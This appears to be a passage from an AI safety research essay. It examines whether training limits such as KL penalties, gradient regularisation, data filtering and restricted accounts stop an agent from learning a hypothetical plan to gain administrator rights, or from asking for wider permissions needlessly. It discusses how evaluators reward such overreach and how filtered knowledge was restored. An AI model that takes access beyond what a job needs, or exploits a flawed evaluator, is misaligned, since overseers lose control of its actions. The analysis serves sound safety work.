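| Limit during training | Rule-based reward, 0.5B | Rule-based reward, 1.5B | Language-model judge, 0.5B | Language-model judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
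| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered accuracy or barely changed it, which supports the developers' decision to drop it, but with the judge it prevented a collapse. Gradient regularisation did best in all four cases. It also did better than the KL penalty in a test on general instructions, where a three-billion-parameter model beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularisation and 52.8% with the penalty. Gradient regularisation added only about 90 milliseconds to a training step in which writing the answers took 7.4 seconds.

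Rule-based rewards can also mislead when the proposer has no limits. After the first 250 training steps on a harder set of maths problems, the unregularised model kept improving on the easiest questions but got worse on the hardest. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest questions rose slightly over the same period.

The researchers warn that their method, gradient regularisation, could favour a region where the score is wrong but flat. Plan C may be in such a region. Many versions of it finish nearly all the transfers, so small changes to the plan hardly affect its score. Gradient regularisation then wouldn't push the proposer away from C, and it doesn't preserve C's low initial probability either.

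### Does reinforcement learning add new strategies?

A limit on the proposer would be more likely to survive further training if that training could only change how often the model proposes plans that the initial model already produced. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods mostly do this. They gave initial and trained models up to 1,024 attempts at problems in maths, coding and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

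The trained models did better with one attempt, but the initial models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts on one set of maths problems, an initial model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses don't explain the initial models' success, because the researchers found at least one correct argument for 24 of the 25 hard problems they checked that an initial model had solved.

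Krishnamurthy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by controlling which methods a model knew. Some of their puzzles were easier to solve by working forwards, and others by working backwards. After reinforcement learning, models taught only one method reached about 50% to 60% accuracy on harder puzzles, and none invented the other method. Models taught both reached at least 95%, because reinforcement learning taught them which method suited which puzzle. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that needed a new strategy.

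Other experiments did produce solutions that the initial model almost never found. Sun and colleagues trained a model on programming puzzles in a language they had invented. The initial model had solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts, and rewarding only complete solutions produced no improvement. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and after about 100 steps switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For another 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs worked. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved the whole family of puzzles.

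Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, checked every step of a model's discovery of a new strategy. They taught a small model to simplify strings of symbols one step at a time, then gave it problems that could not be solved that way within the permitted length. The initial model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest problems. Reinforcement learning taught it to merge several steps into valid shortcuts, and it could then solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. A four-billion-parameter language model learned similar shortcuts for logic circuits. It solved 57 of 160 problems within 16 attempts, though its starting version had rarely solved any within 1,024.

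The model's earlier practice also mattered. When its early training included just as many simplifying steps but fewer in a row, it largely failed to develop the shortcuts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues also find, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, that models can learn new skills by combining old ones.

The two sets of results are compatible if training needs some success to reinforce. With all-or-nothing scores, when every answer in a GRPO group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Partial credit or a few worked examples can supply the missing signal. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added about 20 worked solutions from a teacher in each of three rounds of training. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points across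 five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The models trained with the worked solutions solved 226 of the 538 problems that the initial models couldn't, but failed on 38 that the initial models had solved.

Training could make C common whichever side of this debate is right. If training only changes how often the proposer produces plans it can already produce, it can still raise C's probability from one in a million to one half, because that probability isn't zero to begin with. Even 1,024 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 0.3%, so a plan that looks absent may just be rare. If training can build new strategies from familiar steps, C is a likely candidate because the company's evaluator gives partial credit for each finished transfer and debugging practice teaches most of the steps in the right order.

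### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can instead keep the proposer from learning what a dangerous plan requires. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the text used to train language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore this knowledge through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of training on related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after initial training. But the defence failed when an attacker combined further training with documents the model could read while answering.

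Actively suppressing a capability can make the limit more durable. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained on filtered text alone.

Both studies tested attempts to put the missing knowledge back directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead rewards results and lets the model find its own way to them. The Chinese lab Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to let anyone download the model. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases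 Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning. If so, the cuts came too late to remove anything the base model had already learned. Much of the remaining improvement may also come from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

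Filtering should therefore work best for facts that a model can't easily infer or look up. C needs few such facts. An agent that can read error messages and technical manuals can learn how permissions work while doing its job, much as the attackers' documents restored the missing biology. Removing knowledge of permissions would also make the agent worse at repairing scripts.

### Taking only the access a job needs

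The company may also want the agent to keep the milder habit of asking for wider permissions (plan B) only when a job needs them. The experiments above measured reasoning and knowledge, so applying their results to this habit is an extrapolation.

The habit would erode if extra access helped even slightly on jobs that don't need it. Suppose extra access raises the score by one point out of 100 because it occasionally lets the agent fix a failed repair. With a β of 0.05 and a fixed reference, training can multiply the odds of asking by exp(0.01/0.05), or 1.22. An agent that asked needlessly on 1% of jobs would then do so on about 1.2%. If training resets the reference after each of 50 rounds, the factor becomes e^10, or about 22,000, and the agent would ask on over 99% of jobs.

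With a two-point penalty for unneeded access, extra access would lower the score by one point overall, and the same 50 rounds would almost eliminate the needless requests. The evaluator has to identify unneeded requests to apply the penalty, so the developers could build training jobs for which they already know what access is needed.

Standard GRPO makes small leads more dangerous because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If all the other plans in a group tie, a one-point lead counts as much as a 35-point lead. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant without this division, so a small lead has only a small effect.

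Training only on successful runs could also spread the habit of taking more than a task requires. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a method that discards failed attempts and imitates successful ones. The model trained by imitation copied useless steps along with useful ones, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures. If the backlog agent requested unnecessary permissions and then repaired the scripts, imitation would reinforce both actions. GRPO would discourage the request only if such requests were more common in low-scoring runs, which is another reason to penalize them in the score.

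The training jobs should include some that need wider permissions and some that don't, because if every job needed them, training wouldn't teach the agent to tell the difference. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models learned to match the method to the puzzle only after seeing both methods, and they still did so when 90% of the puzzles were of one kind. So the jobs that don't need wider permissions could be a minority.

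The developers can train the agent under an account that can't gain administrator rights, so that attempts at C fail, score badly and become rarer. But if the agent later works and continues training under an account where C succeeds, its evaluator will again reward C, much as the game-draft search went back to rare teams without the ban. The account restriction and the penalty for C in the score therefore both have to stay in place after training.
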